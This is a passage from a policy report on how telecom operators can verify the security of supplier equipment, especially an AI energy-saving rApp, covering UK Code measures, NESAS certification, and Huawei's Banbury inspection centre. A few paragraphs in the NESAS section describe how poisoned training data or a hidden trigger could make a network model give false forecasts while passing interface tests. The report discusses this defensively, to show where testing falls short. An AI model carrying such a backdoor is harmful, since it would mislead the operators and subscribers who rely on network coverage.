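| M8.02 | Ensure before the award that someone has tested the equipment's interfaces with invalid and random inputs | 31 March 2025 |
| M8.03 | Accept third-party tests only if they are repeatable, independent and applicable | 31 March 2025 |
| M8.04 | Make security a significant factor when buying Security Critical Functions | 31 March 2025 |
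| M10.36 to M10.38 | Require a security declaration that records differences between product lines and has sign-off at an appropriate level | New contracts already, all contracts by 31 March 2027 |
| M10.39 | Require the full findings behind any international security certificate that the supplier claims | As above |
| M10.40 | Hold the supplier by contract to the standard in its declaration | As above |
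| M10.43 | Require the names, versions and support periods of major third-party components, including open-source ones | As above |

An operator that buys the rApp in late 2026 should therefore be following every measure in the table, because only contracts from before the cut-off dates have until the end of March 2027. Operators seem to be some way behind the rules. Ofcom found many of them reluctant to test before awarding a contract, during a year that ended about seven months after the deadline for M8.01 and M8.02.

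Total cost of ownership in M4.02 means the purchase price plus later security costs, such as extra staff and monitoring. Suppose one rApp costs £1m and needs £0.5m of additional monitoring, while a rival costs £1.3m and needs £0.1m. The rival is £0.1m cheaper overall, but a buyer comparing only prices would reject it. Counting these costs gives careful suppliers some of the reward they would miss in Akerlof's market, but only if the operator can tell which product needs less monitoring.

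The contract measures matter because the British rules place no duties on suppliers directly. M10.40 makes the declaration a contractual promise, so the operator has a claim against a supplier that breaks it. M10.39 stops a supplier from sending a certificate without the findings behind it. M10.37, which covers differences between product lines, may be especially revealing for AI because a supplier's data scientists may well work under looser controls than its programmers.

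M10.43 is harder to apply to AI. A published model that the supplier has adapted fairly clearly counts as a third-party component, but the measure doesn't mention training data. An operator that wants to know which datasets the supplier used should explicitly ask for that information in the contract.

Operators can also skip some of these checks when an AI feature arrives as an update. The UK Code doesn't treat a software upgrade as a new contract if the scope and scale of the work stay the same. M10.53 and M14.03 list the requirements that equipment must still meet after an upgrade or patch, but these don't include the tests in M8.01 and M8.02. An operator could test the rApp thoroughly before signing, then install a retrained model without repeating the tests, and still satisfy M10.53 and M14.03, though its general legal duty to reduce risks would still apply.

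### What the Code requires of automation

The government's change log, *Draft Revised Telecommunications Security Code of Practice* (2026), shows that the July 2026 revision added the passages that class automation as a likely Security Critical Function and Network Oversight Function. Previously, operators had to work out for themselves whether a product like the rApp met the definitions. They can still decide that one of their functions isn't security critical, but they should be able to demonstrate this, for example with a risk assessment.

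Operators should normally assume that skilled attackers are targeting a Network Oversight Function and may have gone undetected. By 31 March 2027, they have to monitor changes to it in real time and rebuild it from known-good software every 24 months. They also have to keep it out of places whose physical security they can't guarantee, and the Code gives shared data centres as an example. By 31 March 2028, the equipment should normally be in the UK and operated by UK-based staff, as far as is reasonably practicable. These conditions would be difficult to meet for an rApp hosted on a cloud company's computers abroad.

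Paragraphs 2.66 to 2.72 cover the decision to automate. The government is broadly in favour, because automation reduces human error and speeds up security fixes. The 2022 regulations even require operators to change Security Critical Functions through automated functions where possible. But operators also have to consider which activities are suitable, and the UK Code lists nine points for this:

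- the risks, and how to reduce them
- whether the data behind the decisions comes from a trusted source
- validation of inputs, including data, scripts and business rules
- review of changes to scripts or configuration
- whether the outputs are as expected
- access limited to what the task needs
- alarms when an automated process stops
- how easily the operator could undo a failed change
- how easily it could go back to a manual process

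Every automated process also needs a named business and operational owner.

The platform can switch a cell back on, so a single mistake by the rApp is easy to undo. A return to manual operation is less realistic, because no team could make 960,000 decisions a day. The practical fallback is probably to leave every cell on and accept the higher electricity cost.

Checking the outputs is harder. If the rApp sends a valid instruction and the cell switches off, the output is technically as expected, even if the forecast behind it was wrong. To catch such an error, the operator needs an independent assessment of which cells should stay on, and these paragraphs don't explain where that would come from.

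Regulation 8 of the 2022 regulations also requires one authorised person to propose, and another to approve, any significant or manual change to a Security Critical Function before it is made. Nobody could do this for each cell that the rApp switches off, but routine switching is probably not a significant change, whereas installing a new model that will control 10,000 cells surely is. The supplier's claim that no new model reaches the network without the operator's approval therefore describes a control that the operator probably needs by law.

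Paragraph 2.72 of the Code refers operators to the NCSC's machine learning principles for further advice. The principles cover a model from design to operation, and the Code notes that they apply equally to automation. But the reference does not create a separate measure, and operators have to work out for themselves which principles they can check as buyers when another company trained the model.

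None of the measures in the Code's "New Measures" section names AI. The closest is M23.03, which operators should complete by 31 December 2028. They have to ensure that the data and software in "automation pipelines" are validated and come from a trusted source, and check that the outputs are as expected. For the rApp, this clearly covers the traffic reports the model reads every 15 minutes. It arguably covers the training data too, but the Code's glossary doesn't define an automation pipeline. The measure doesn't set a level of validation, so two operators could do very different amounts of checking and both believe they comply.

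Two other new measures, due by 31 December 2029, would help with AI components. M24.03 recommends threat modelling, in which an operator works out who might attack a system and how. M24.06 covers the accounts that automated services use to act on the network. The rApp should have its own account, with only the privileges its task requires. This would limit a compromised rApp to little more than switching cells on and off, though it wouldn't improve the rApp's forecasts.

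### Rules in the EU, India and the United States

The EU's NIS2 directive, on the cybersecurity of important services, sets similar but more general duties. It requires telecom operators of every size to manage supply-chain risks. They must consider the quality of each direct supplier's products and how securely the supplier develops them. The directive has no equivalent of M8.03, so operators have more freedom to decide which test reports to accept. EU countries had until October 2024 to write the directive into national law, and many missed the deadline.

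The EU's 5G toolbox, which member states agreed in January 2020, focuses more on which suppliers an operator may use. It recommends, but doesn't require, that governments assess each supplier's risk profile and keep high-risk suppliers out of sensitive parts of the network. In January 2026, the European Commission proposed revising the EU's Cybersecurity Act to allow binding restrictions on such suppliers in mobile networks. The European Parliament and member states must agree to the proposal before it can take effect. Supplier checks like these don't test how a product behaves, so an rApp from a trusted European company could pass them all and still switch off the wrong cells.

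In India, the state does more of the checking. Since June 2021, operators have had to obtain new network equipment from sources that a government authority has approved as trusted. India is also phasing in mandatory security tests, in which designated laboratories check particular types of equipment against national requirements. These rules save operators some work and make it harder for them to accept a supplier's word. But testing by equipment type may not suit an application whose AI model changes several times a year.

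The United States has moved away from general security rules for telecom carriers. In late 2024, the public learned of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage campaign that infiltrated at least eight American communications companies. In January 2025, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that a wiretapping law also requires carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access, and it proposed detailed cybersecurity requirements. On 20 November 2025, the commissioners voted two to one to rescind the ruling and withdraw the proposals. The draft order in the FCC's *Protecting the Nation’s Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) argued that the previous commission had misread the law and that cooperation with carriers worked better.

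In place of the ruling, the FCC pointed to voluntary commitments by the carriers, such as faster patching, reviews of who has access, more active searches for intruders and more information sharing. These would probably have helped against Salt Typhoon, which exploited publicly known weaknesses, but none commits the carriers to testing what suppliers deliver. Some narrower rules remain, including restrictions on equipment from companies the FCC considers a security threat. An American carrier that accepted the laboratory's report on version 4.2 as evidence about version 4.3 might be taking a foolish risk, but the FCC could no longer use the rescinded ruling to question that decision.

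## What does a telecom security certificate prove?

Mobile operators are most likely to see certificates based on NESAS, the GSMA's scheme of process audits and product tests. A supplier that advertises NESAS compliance may have passed only the audit, because the product tests come afterwards.

GSMA's *Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme* (2025), the framework document for NESAS 3.0, describes rules that any organisation can use to run a scheme. That organisation, called the scheme owner, decides whether to issue certificates, so NESAS itself doesn't certify anything. GSMA runs one such scheme, and Germany's government runs another.

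### How the audit works

The supplier first compares its own processes with 21 requirements, covering areas such as code review, control over who can change the code, security testing, staff training and handling newly discovered flaws. It then signs a conformance claim. The standard form in GSMA's *NESAS Assessment Methodology for Vendor Development and Product Lifecycle Processes* (2025) describes the claim as "an honestly held view".

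Next, auditors who are independent of the supplier read its process documents and tell it which requirements it doesn't seem to meet. The supplier can ask for four to eight weeks to send whatever is missing. The auditors then visit a site where engineers use the processes, interview staff and look at records. GSMA expects the visit to last about four days and advises auditors to examine only samples. Its model agenda for the last day allows six hours for ten requirements, including all five on handling reported flaws, an average of 36 minutes per requirement without a lunch break.

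According to GSMA's guidelines for auditors, the supplier shouldn't know in advance which records the auditors will pick. Under the guidelines, auditors choose representative samples instead of random ones, except for changes to the source code, where they check a random selection. Representative sampling is reasonable if the supplier uses five programming languages, because a random sample could easily miss one. But auditors have to judge what is representative in a company they have known for a few weeks.

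A supplier must meet all 21 requirements to count as compliant. If it fails some, it can fix the problems and ask the auditors to check again, as long as everything is done within three months. A compliant result therefore describes the supplier's processes after any fixes, and a customer who reads only the result can't tell how many fixes were needed.

The supplier and the auditors both sign the final report once they agree that it reflects the auditors' findings. Auditors in many fields let a company correct factual errors, but requiring the supplier's agreement also gives it some influence over the wording. The supplier and the scheme owner receive the full report, and the supplier largely decides who else can read it. The public summary marks each requirement only as compliant or non-compliant, and the scheme owner needs the supplier's permission to publish it.

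### What the laboratory does

Once the supplier has passed the audit, it can choose a laboratory from the scheme owner's list, contract with it directly, and send it a product to test. Any company, including an equipment supplier, may own a laboratory, but the laboratory must be independent of the company whose product it tests.

The laboratory first checks whether the supplier used the audited processes to build this product. The supplier sends a declaration with supporting evidence, such as examples of code reviews and security test reports. GSMA wants auditors to define acceptable evidence "as loosely as possible", so that a supplier doesn't need a new audit each time it changes a tool. For some requirements, the supplier may explain why it has no evidence. This check is the weakest part of NESAS, because the supplier chooses which examples represent its normal practice.

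The second task is to test the product against Security Assurance Specifications (SCASes). The general SCAS, 3GPP's TS 33.117, applies to every product. Other SCASes cover particular functions, such as a base station or the core function that registers phones. The supplier declares which functions the product contains, then agrees on the scope and a test plan with the laboratory. The supplier can exclude functions from the evaluation, but the report must list any it leaves out. The laboratory must run every test within the agreed scope or explain in writing why a test doesn't apply.

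The general SCAS includes these three tests:

- **Encryption.** TLS is the protocol that encrypts connections to websites, and 5G core functions use it too. In a test reproduced in itecspec's *4.2 Security functional requirements and related test cases*, the tester sets up a device that offers only forbidden TLS versions or algorithms and tries to connect. The product should refuse. It should accept a connection that follows the rules.
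- **Open ports.** A port is a numbered entry point for network traffic. The tester scans the product from outside and compares the ports that respond with those in the supplier's documentation. An undocumented port is a failure.
- **Malformed messages.** The tester sends large numbers of invalid or unexpected messages to the product's interfaces. The product should keep working.

Each test has an expected result that anyone can read beforehand, so two competent laboratories should reach the same answer. However, the standards bodies that write the SCASes design them to resist only attackers of medium ability, who are above the basic level but lack significant skills and resources. Operators of Network Oversight Functions in Britain should normally assume they face more capable attackers than that.

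GSMA's rules require the laboratory to write a report listing the release tested, its configuration, the tools used, every test with its result, and anything the laboratory couldn't test. GSMA leaves the operator to decide from this report whether the product is secure enough.

The laboratory gives the report to the supplier, and the scheme owner gets a copy only if it is going to list the product on its website. A supplier can therefore keep poor results private, so public lists don't show how often products do badly. For example, the laboratory atsec's *NESAS Product Evaluations* page lists 18 products it has evaluated, with versions and SCAS numbers but no results.

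The main differences between the audit and the laboratory evaluation are as follows:

| | Process audit | Laboratory evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the examiner? | The scheme owner sets the procedure and may let the supplier choose | The supplier, from a list of authorised laboratories |
| Who pays? | Normally the supplier | The supplier |
| What does the examiner check? | Samples of records, plus interviews | One product release, plus the supplier's evidence that it followed the audited processes |
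| What can the public see? | At most, a result for each requirement | Usually no more than the product's name, version and SCASes |
| How long does the result last? | Two years, or less if the processes change or a serious breach may have affected them | It covers one release, and the scheme owner sets an expiry date |

The same company can audit suppliers and evaluate their products. atsec's *Telecommunication Industry* page, for example, describes the firm as a GSMA-appointed auditor and an authorised product evaluator. Such a firm has a commercial reason to keep suppliers happy, but it could lose its authorisation if it does careless work.

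The rules are less clear about updates. A new release "will" trigger the need for an up-to-date evaluation according to the framework document, but it "may" do so according to the rules for laboratories, which GSMA gives priority if the two conflict. For a product like the rApp, with several new models a year, the wording could determine whether every model is tested or only the first.

### What the tests cover when a product contains AI

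3GPP has a separate SCAS, TS 33.521, for the Network Data Analytics Function, which supplies other core functions with statistics and predictions. There is a structural reason to doubt that this document includes tests of the model, though an operator might reasonably expect them.

A SCAS turns a standard into tests that apply to every supplier's product. 3GPP standardises which data the analytics function can collect, how other functions request a prediction and what form the answer takes, but it leaves the model to the supplier. Every product should reject a forbidden TLS version, but there is no single correct forecast of how busy a district will be next Friday, and the standards don't set an acceptable error.

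Suppose an attacker altered the training data so that the model always forecasts low demand in one district on Friday evenings. The analytics function would still encrypt its connections, reject requests from unauthorised functions and survive malformed messages. So it could pass all the tests of its interfaces and access controls while sending false predictions to the rest of the network. A hidden trigger in the model would be just as hard to find with these tests.

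An operator can check this in the laboratory's report, which must list every test by name. The operator can look for tests that used poisoned training data, deliberately distorted inputs or hidden triggers, but is unlikely to find any. If there are none, the operator should treat the result as evidence only about the software around the model.

The process audit has a similar gap, because none of its 21 requirements mentions models or training data. GSMA defines software as a set of instructions in a formal language. That definition clearly includes program code but fits model weights poorly, because they are numbers. An auditor could read the requirements broadly and ask how the supplier controls changes to its models, but could also leave that question out and still follow the rules.

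Recent work hasn't closed these gaps. GSMA's list of changes for version 3.0 includes new requirements for laboratory staff and vulnerability testing, but nothing on trained models. 3GPP's security work on AI has mostly concerned access, meaning which core functions may fetch or share a model. GSMA also publishes benchmarks for language models in telecoms, but they mainly measure how well a model handles telecom tasks and are not part of NESAS.

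GSMA could add AI tests without redesigning the scheme. It can adopt new SCASes for new types of product, and since 2023 it has allowed standards bodies other than 3GPP to write them. The O-RAN Alliance would be a natural choice to write one for rApps. Agreeing on expected results would be the hard part, because a cell that is safe to switch off in one network may be essential in another.

### The dispute over NESAS

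Britain's NCSC considers NESAS's "private, paper-based assessments", as currently defined, unlikely to give customers useful evidence about a product's security. It objects more generally to audits whose evidence is not widely available and testable.

GSMA's *Why technical standards and policies go hand in hand* presents NESAS as a global baseline that combines standard requirements with independent testing and auditing, so that suppliers can demonstrate compliance once rather than repeatedly. For example, if 50 operators each audited the same ten suppliers, they would carry out 500 audits, whereas a shared scheme would need ten.

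The NCSC's criticism may not have been written with version 3.0 in mind. The same sentence appears in the NCSC's original 2022 guidance. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology kept it, including the words "as currently defined", in the UK Code of July 2026, 17 months after GSMA issued version 3.0. Few people commented on that annex during the consultation, and the UK government's summary of their comments doesn't mention NESAS.

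"Paper-based" is a fair description of the step in version 3.0 that connects the audit to the product, where the laboratory reads examples that the supplier has chosen. The process as a whole involves more than reading documents, since auditors normally visit the supplier and question its engineers, and laboratory staff test a working product. GSMA also clarified in 2023 that the laboratories must be independent.

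An operator still can't see the auditors' reasoning, or even the laboratory's results, unless the supplier agrees. British operators can avoid this by using the contract to demand the full findings, as measure M10.39 instructs. An operator without such a clause may receive only a list of requirements marked "compliant".

Version 3.0 meets the NCSC's condition that customers can revalidate outside evidence fairly well, because the laboratory has to describe its test environment in enough detail to rebuild it. An operator with the full report and the same release could repeat the TLS test and compare the results. The NCSC also expects a random part of the evidence to be revalidated beforehand, but NESAS has no step for this.

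Version 3.0 only partly addresses the NCSC's concern about customer-specific versions of products. A NESAS evaluation applies to one named release, so an operator can compare that name with the one on its own delivery. But the delivered software could differ from the evaluated software even if the names match. GSMA requires auditors to record a cryptographic fingerprint of every document they review, but it doesn't require the laboratory's report to include a fingerprint of the software. An operator could ask the laboratory to add one, which would take almost no work.

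On balance, the laboratory tests deserve more credit than the NCSC gives them. A full report on the right release could meet the UK Code's conditions for third-party tests, at least for the properties that the SCASes cover. The NCSC has better reason to doubt the process audit, especially when the operator sees only the summary. GSMA describes NESAS as a baseline to which operators and governments may add requirements, so its disagreement with the NCSC is more about how much work NESAS saves operators than about whether they need further checks.

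### Certificates in Germany, the EU and the United States

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) uses NESAS as the basis for a government certificate. The auditing and testing follow the same approach, but a public body that the supplier didn't choose reviews the results before certifying the product. One product on atsec's list, a Mavenir core function that helps other core functions find each other, went through the BSI scheme in April 2026. To the extent that the German scheme relies on the same SCASes, it has the same gap on AI, because reviewing the test results carefully doesn't add the missing tests.

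The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has been preparing a certification scheme for 5G since 2021, and the part on network equipment is expected to build on NESAS. A common certificate would save suppliers from repeating the process in each member state. It would give operators new evidence about an AI component only if ENISA adds requirements for models.

Under SCS 9001, a standard from the US Telecommunications Industry Association, an outside auditor certifies how a company manages security across its business and its own suppliers. The certificate could give an operator useful evidence about how the rApp's developer chooses the companies that provide its data or its original model. But it covers the company's management system and doesn't require a laboratory to test a particular release.

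Standards of this kind normally require auditors to return between full audits to see whether the company still follows its processes. GSMA points out that NESAS instead relies on the laboratory to check that the supplier applied its processes to each evaluated product. A supplier that submits no new products can therefore go two years without a further check.

### A certificate for the rApp's host platform

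Suppose the operator's energy-saving rApp runs on a control platform from a large equipment supplier. The supplier has passed a NESAS audit, and a laboratory has tested the platform against the general SCAS and the SCAS for management functions. This example is realistic, since Nokia's MantaRay NM network management system was evaluated against both in July 2025.

The operator could learn from the full report that the platform refused weak encryption, had no undocumented open ports and withstood malformed messages. These results also matter for the rApp, because a secure platform makes it harder for an attacker to take control and replace the rApp, feed it false traffic reports or send their own instructions to the base stations.

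The operator would first have to check that it runs the tested release with a comparable configuration. atsec lists the Nokia system as version 25R1-NM "with PP1519", which appears to be a patch. An operator with a different patch would need to know what had changed.

The certificate wouldn't cover the rApp, which comes from another company. The auditors never visited that company's developers, and the platform's supplier had no reason to include the rApp in the product under test. The operator would learn nothing from the report about the rApp's training data, whether the operator received the same model as the testers, or whether the rApp leaves essential cells on.

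The platform's certificate only partly supports the supplier's claim about updates. If the laboratory found that the platform's access controls worked, an outsider would have difficulty installing a new version of the rApp. But the rApp's supplier might have a legitimate account for delivering updates, and the platform could accept a badly retrained model from that account unless the operator required approval for each update before installation.

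The rApp's supplier could also seek its own NESAS results. There is probably no SCAS for energy-saving rApps, in which case the laboratory can use the general SCAS alone. GSMA warns that such an evaluation might miss threats specific to what the product does. Here, one such threat is a wrong forecast that switches off the only cell covering a valley, and the general SCAS has no test for that.

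## Who can check a supplier independently, and what access do they need?

An operator learns very little about the example rApp from a certificate for the platform it runs on, so someone has to examine the rApp itself. The operator can use its own staff, hire a laboratory or rely on a government laboratory. Outside researchers may also choose to examine it. Few of these checkers fully meet the three conditions in the Vendor Security Assessment (VSA): independence from the supplier, technical competence and knowledge of the supplier's day-to-day work.

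### Four kinds of checker

An operator's own engineers know best which cells a town or valley depends on. They are independent of the supplier but not of the decision to buy, because their colleagues may already have included the energy savings in next year's budget.

A commissioned laboratory has specialists, but its independence depends largely on who hires it and who picks the tests. A laboratory working for the operator has no reason to please the supplier, but it still needs the supplier's permission to look inside the product. It may also struggle to get the supplier to fix problems. In evidence for the Intelligence and Security Committee's June 2013 parliamentary report, *Foreign Investment in the Critical National Infrastructure*, the British intelligence agency GCHQ said that independent testers had too little influence over a company as large as Huawei.

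A government laboratory has no product to sell and can examine equipment on behalf of every operator in the country. But it has limited time and will probably prioritize a base station that every operator uses over one company's energy-saving application.

The VSA treats outside researchers as essential because there is too much network equipment for customers to examine alone. It expects external teams to test some major releases, partly without a set scope, so that the supplier can't steer them away from a weakness. Researchers' main difficulty is access, because they can't normally buy an rApp or a network to run it on, whereas anyone can download an open-weight model. They also choose what to study, so a product may have no published flaws because nobody has looked for them.

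| Checker | Independence | Competence | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Independent of the supplier, but may want the purchase to go ahead | Knows its own network, often lacks AI specialists | Whatever the contract allows |
| Commissioned laboratory | Good if the operator hires it, weaker if the supplier does | Usually high in its own field | Whatever the supplier agrees to |
| Government laboratory | No commercial interest in the result | Potentially high, but with limited capacity | Often good, because suppliers want to keep the market |
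| Outside researchers | Usually high | Varies widely | Often only public material |

### The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre

The most detailed public record of independent inspection in telecoms comes from the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), which Huawei owned. The British operator BT began buying Huawei equipment under a 2005 contract, and other operators followed. Britain's Security Service warned that the Chinese state could, in theory, exploit weaknesses in the equipment. In 2010, the government persuaded Huawei to open the centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire.

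Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who needed a high level of government security clearance. The director, a former deputy director at GCHQ, controlled hiring and the budget. The Intelligence and Security Committee still thought Huawei was in effect policing itself. It also noted that only three of the five operators with Huawei equipment used the centre, because doing so was voluntary.

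The committee wanted GCHQ to employ the centre's staff, but the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), a review by the National Security Adviser, recommended against this. As Huawei employees, the inspectors could see the company's code and talk to its designers. Huawei's confidentiality agreements with hundreds of its suppliers would have hindered outsiders.

The review proposed closer supervision instead, and an Oversight Board began work in 2014. A senior GCHQ official chaired it and had the final say in disagreements. A Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government, the operators and Huawei. GCHQ also led the appointment of the centre's senior staff. Every year, the government paid the accountancy firm Ernst & Young to audit whether the centre worked independently of Huawei's headquarters.

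Huawei funded the inspections but did not decide what the inspectors examined. The centre, the operators and the NCSC set the priorities together, and the NCSC approved the final programme. A NESAS laboratory is less independent of the supplier, which hires it and agrees on the test plan with it.

Inspection on this scale takes a lot of work. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019), the centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018 and completed 42 evaluations that year, 39 of single products and three of operators' wider deployments. That is nearly one person-year per evaluation, including time spent on tool-building and other tasks.

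### Matching the inspected code to the deployed software

Programmers write source code, and a set of tools turns it into a binary, the file of machine instructions that the equipment runs. Inspectors prefer source code because binaries are much harder to read. But their findings apply to a network only if the code they read produced the binary in that network. To check this, the centre tried to build its own binaries from the source code and compare them with Huawei's. The files could differ, but the centre needed an explanation for any differences.

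The first attempt, in 2011, failed because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the code for features that British operators had bought, as the HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) explained. The 2013 review nevertheless called Huawei's cooperation exemplary. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016, and the centre appears to have received it since 2017. An inspector can't tell whether a supplier's deliveries are complete from how prompt and friendly the supplier is.

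Even with the full code, the centre had trouble reproducing Huawei's software. It found source code from earlier builds left on the build machines, and outdated tools that could produce different outputs from the same input. Some components had the same version number but different contents. By 2018, the centre had reproduced one broadband product, but no British operator could install that version because it depended on other versions that their networks didn't have.

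The centre had matched eight builds by the end of 2019. The NCSC still doubted that Huawei would continue producing matching builds, because these came from a special project for Britain rather than Huawei's normal build process. A match also shows only that the inspectors have read the right code, not that the software is secure.

### What the inspectors found that documents had not shown

In June 2018, Huawei staff in Shanghai described to British officials how the company managed outside software components, and presented some general evidence that developers followed the process. The NCSC then picked one component, OpenSSL, a free library that encrypts network connections, and asked for specific searches of Huawei's live development database. The searches showed that developers could use an unmanageable number of OpenSSL versions, including unsupported ones with known flaws. Huawei had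 written in a 2013 white paper that its central repository let it manage such components throughout their life.

The centre also counted the copies of OpenSSL in the software for a 4G base station. One release contained 70 full copies of four different versions, plus 304 partial copies of 14 versions. If someone discovered a flaw in OpenSSL, Huawei's developers would have to check every copy. A later release had only six full copies and 17 partial ones, but it appeared to contain code with 10 publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006.

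Huawei's coding rules banned certain functions that copy data without checking whether it fits in the space available, a weakness that attackers often exploit. The centre examined the software on a circuit board that handles traffic from outside the network and found that about 11% of direct calls to one family of copying functions went to unsafe versions. Some files also redefined the names of safe functions so that they called unsafe ones, which a reviewer searching for approved names could easily have missed.

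An auditor who read only Huawei's policies would have found a coding standard and a process for managing components. The inspectors discovered that developers often didn't follow them, because the inspectors could choose their own questions and look at the code. When the Oversight Board asked for a plan to fix the base station, Huawei sent a document that again mainly described its processes and their intended results.

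### What the inspections could not settle

After eight years of inspections, the HCSEC Oversight Board could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks of Huawei's equipment. The centre knew the products it had examined well, but Huawei's teams worked so differently from one another that its findings didn't necessarily apply to other products. The centre also often had to repeat its work on a single product. In 2019, for example, it analysed five versions of Huawei's 5G base station for four operators.

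The centre also couldn't make Huawei improve. Huawei rejected a 2016 report on its disorderly build process, and later work showed that the problems affected products across the company. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) reports good progress on individual faults but no overall improvement in quality during 2020.

The Oversight Board reported in 2019 that the NCSC did not believe the defects it had found were the result of Chinese state interference. Huawei (2019) went further, claiming that the report confirmed its equipment had no backdoors. Inspectors can't rule out a backdoor in a binary if they can't show which source code produced it. Even if they can, they may miss something in that code. GCHQ had told the parliamentary committee that nobody could go through over a million lines of code and be sure of having found everything.

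No inspection could show how Huawei would respond to future pressure from a government. The VSA leaves out this kind of risk, and operators have to consider it separately. The British government has since required operators to remove Huawei's 5G equipment, as the Telecoms Supply Chain Diversification Council notes.

### Levels of access to an AI component

A checker needs more than source code to examine an AI component, because much of the component's behaviour comes from the model. Access has roughly four levels, each including the ones before it.

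At the first level, the checker can only query the rApp, feeding it traffic reports and seeing which cells it switches off. A hosted service normally allows nothing more. The checker can replay the traffic reports from a stormy night last winter and look for essential cells that the rApp switches off. Finding one disproves the supplier's claim about coverage, but the claim remains unproven if the checker finds none, even after replaying a thousand nights.

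A checker with access to internal scores also sees the forecast behind each decision. Suppose the rApp switches a cell off when it forecasts a load below 20% of capacity. It leaves the cell on whether the forecast is 60% or 21%, but at 21% a small forecasting error could have switched it off. The scores also help the checker tell whether a bad decision came from the model or from the code that checks neighbouring cells.

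A checker that has the model weights and the code to run them can do any number of tests on its own computers without the supplier knowing which ones. It can also calculate which small changes to a traffic report would lower the forecast most, which finds dangerous inputs much faster than trial and error. But it can't tell from the weights alone which data the supplier trained the model on.

The checker needs the training data and records showing where the data came from, who could alter it, and who approved each new model. They also need a reliable way to link these to the delivered model. Otherwise, the supplier could hand over clean data that it never used for training, much as Huawei's headquarters sent incomplete code.

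The table shows what a checker could learn about the supplier's four claims at each level.

| Access | Same model as the testers examined | Trustworthy training data | Needed cells stay on | Controlled updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | May reveal a difference | Almost nothing | Can find failures but not rule them out | May reveal an unannounced change |
| Internal scores | Reveals smaller differences | Odd forecasts may raise suspicion | Also shows near misses | Reveals smaller changes |
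| Weights and code | Can settle it, if the testers recorded a fingerprint of their model | Can search for signs of tampering | Can search for failures systematically | Shows that the model changed, but not who approved it |
| Training data and records | Shows how the supplier made the model | Can test it directly, if the records are complete | Shows which situations the data left out | Can test it for past releases |

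More access doesn't always produce better evidence. An operator that can only query a model, but knows its own terrain and mast locations, may learn more about how the model handles radio coverage than a laboratory that has the model's weights but no map of the area.

### Suppliers' objections and possible answers

A supplier worried about trade secrets can have the checker work where the material is kept. Huawei let the Banbury centre hold all its source code after Huawei's own security teams had approved the building. The rApp's supplier could let a laboratory work on an isolated computer at the supplier's office. The laboratory should be able to bring its own test data and take away a fingerprint of the model it examined.

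Another option is a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor that hides its contents even from the computer's owner. The supplier loads the model and the operator loads its confidential traffic records. A test program both have approved then releases only the results. This works well for repeating a fixed test thousands of times, but less well for open-ended inspection. In Shanghai, the NCSC chose what to look up after hearing Huawei's presentation, which would be difficult if both sides had to approve every question in advance.

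The security objection is also serious, because an attacker could steal an extra copy of the model or use a list of unfixed flaws to plan an attack. The Banbury centre dealt with this by vetting its staff and having clear rules about who should be told about a flaw. It normally told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. In rare cases of national significance, it could delay giving Huawei the full details so that British networks had time to protect themselves, as it did in 2019.

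Several operators can reduce the cost of inspections by sharing one report, but only if they use the same product. If the rApp's supplier retrains the model for each operator, much of that saving disappears.

These arrangements also help an operator interpret a refusal. A supplier concerned only about confidentiality has little reason to reject an inspection on its own premises by a laboratory that both sides trust, so the operator has good reason to be more suspicious of a supplier that rejects every such offer.

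### Audit rights

The operator needs these forms of access in its contract. Measure M10.16 of the UK Code covers audit rights, and the VSA assumes that customers will have enough access to a supplier's processes and equipment before they decide to buy. GCHQ described contracts as the most fragile part of the arrangements for Huawei.

A general right to audit leaves room for delay. Huawei was supposed to deliver source code to the centre within 30 days and hardware within 12 weeks, but it delivered late on six of nine hardware requests in 2020. The Oversight Board concluded that the delays had not harmed the centre's work. It was more concerned that a contractual matter had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined.

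The operator buying the rApp should therefore have a contract clause that specifies the level of access and a deadline for providing it. The clause should also give the operator the right to choose which releases to inspect, send a laboratory in its place and share the findings with other operators. It needs to cover every retrained model, and any company that provides the supplier with data or an original model.

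### The UK Telecoms Lab

The UK Telecoms Lab in Solihull could do some of this work for several operators at once. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set it up with an £80 million investment, and the National Physical Laboratory runs it. According to the National Physical Laboratory's *UK Telecoms Lab*, the lab tests equipment and software in configurations that represent live networks, and uses the VSA as a reference. The lab is working towards a model it calls "test once, benefit all".

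The lab's managing director, Joanna Cavan, told TelecomTV in August 2026 that it works with all the suppliers and operators in Britain's critical telecom infrastructure. The lab has found previously unknown flaws that, she said, could have taken down 95% of the country's mobile coverage. She gave no technical details, so the figure is hard to assess. But if it is roughly right, suppliers and operators had missed very serious flaws despite their own checks.

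Cavan said that the lab also looks for common causes behind individual flaws, and that few similar laboratories exist, though it works with one at Germany's BSI. Its work includes AI in telecoms, but she didn't say whether it tests the trained models inside suppliers' products. An operator that wanted the lab to examine the rApp would need to ask whether it could test the forecasts as well as the software around them.

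### How AI is changing the cost of checking

Much of the cost of inspecting code is skilled labour, and AI can now do some of that work. Cavan said that language models are speeding up the lab's search for vulnerabilities. Telecom Live's *Telcos step up vendor checks as Anthropic’s ‘Mythos’ flags new cyber risks* reports that advanced AI systems such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos have uncovered flaws that older tools often miss. After those discoveries, Randeep Sekhon, technology chief of the Indian operator Bharti Airtel, said that the company was discussing with suppliers what they needed to fix. Findings like these give operators evidence that the supplier didn't select.

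AI could change some operators' decisions by making checks cheaper. In the earlier calculation, an operator that bore 30% of the loss would skip a £0.25m check that was worth £0.18m to it. If AI cut the price to £0.1m without reducing the benefit, the operator would buy the check. But an AI tool can inspect only the files it receives, so it would still need access. Attackers can use similar tools, which makes it more dangerous to leave a flaw unfixed.

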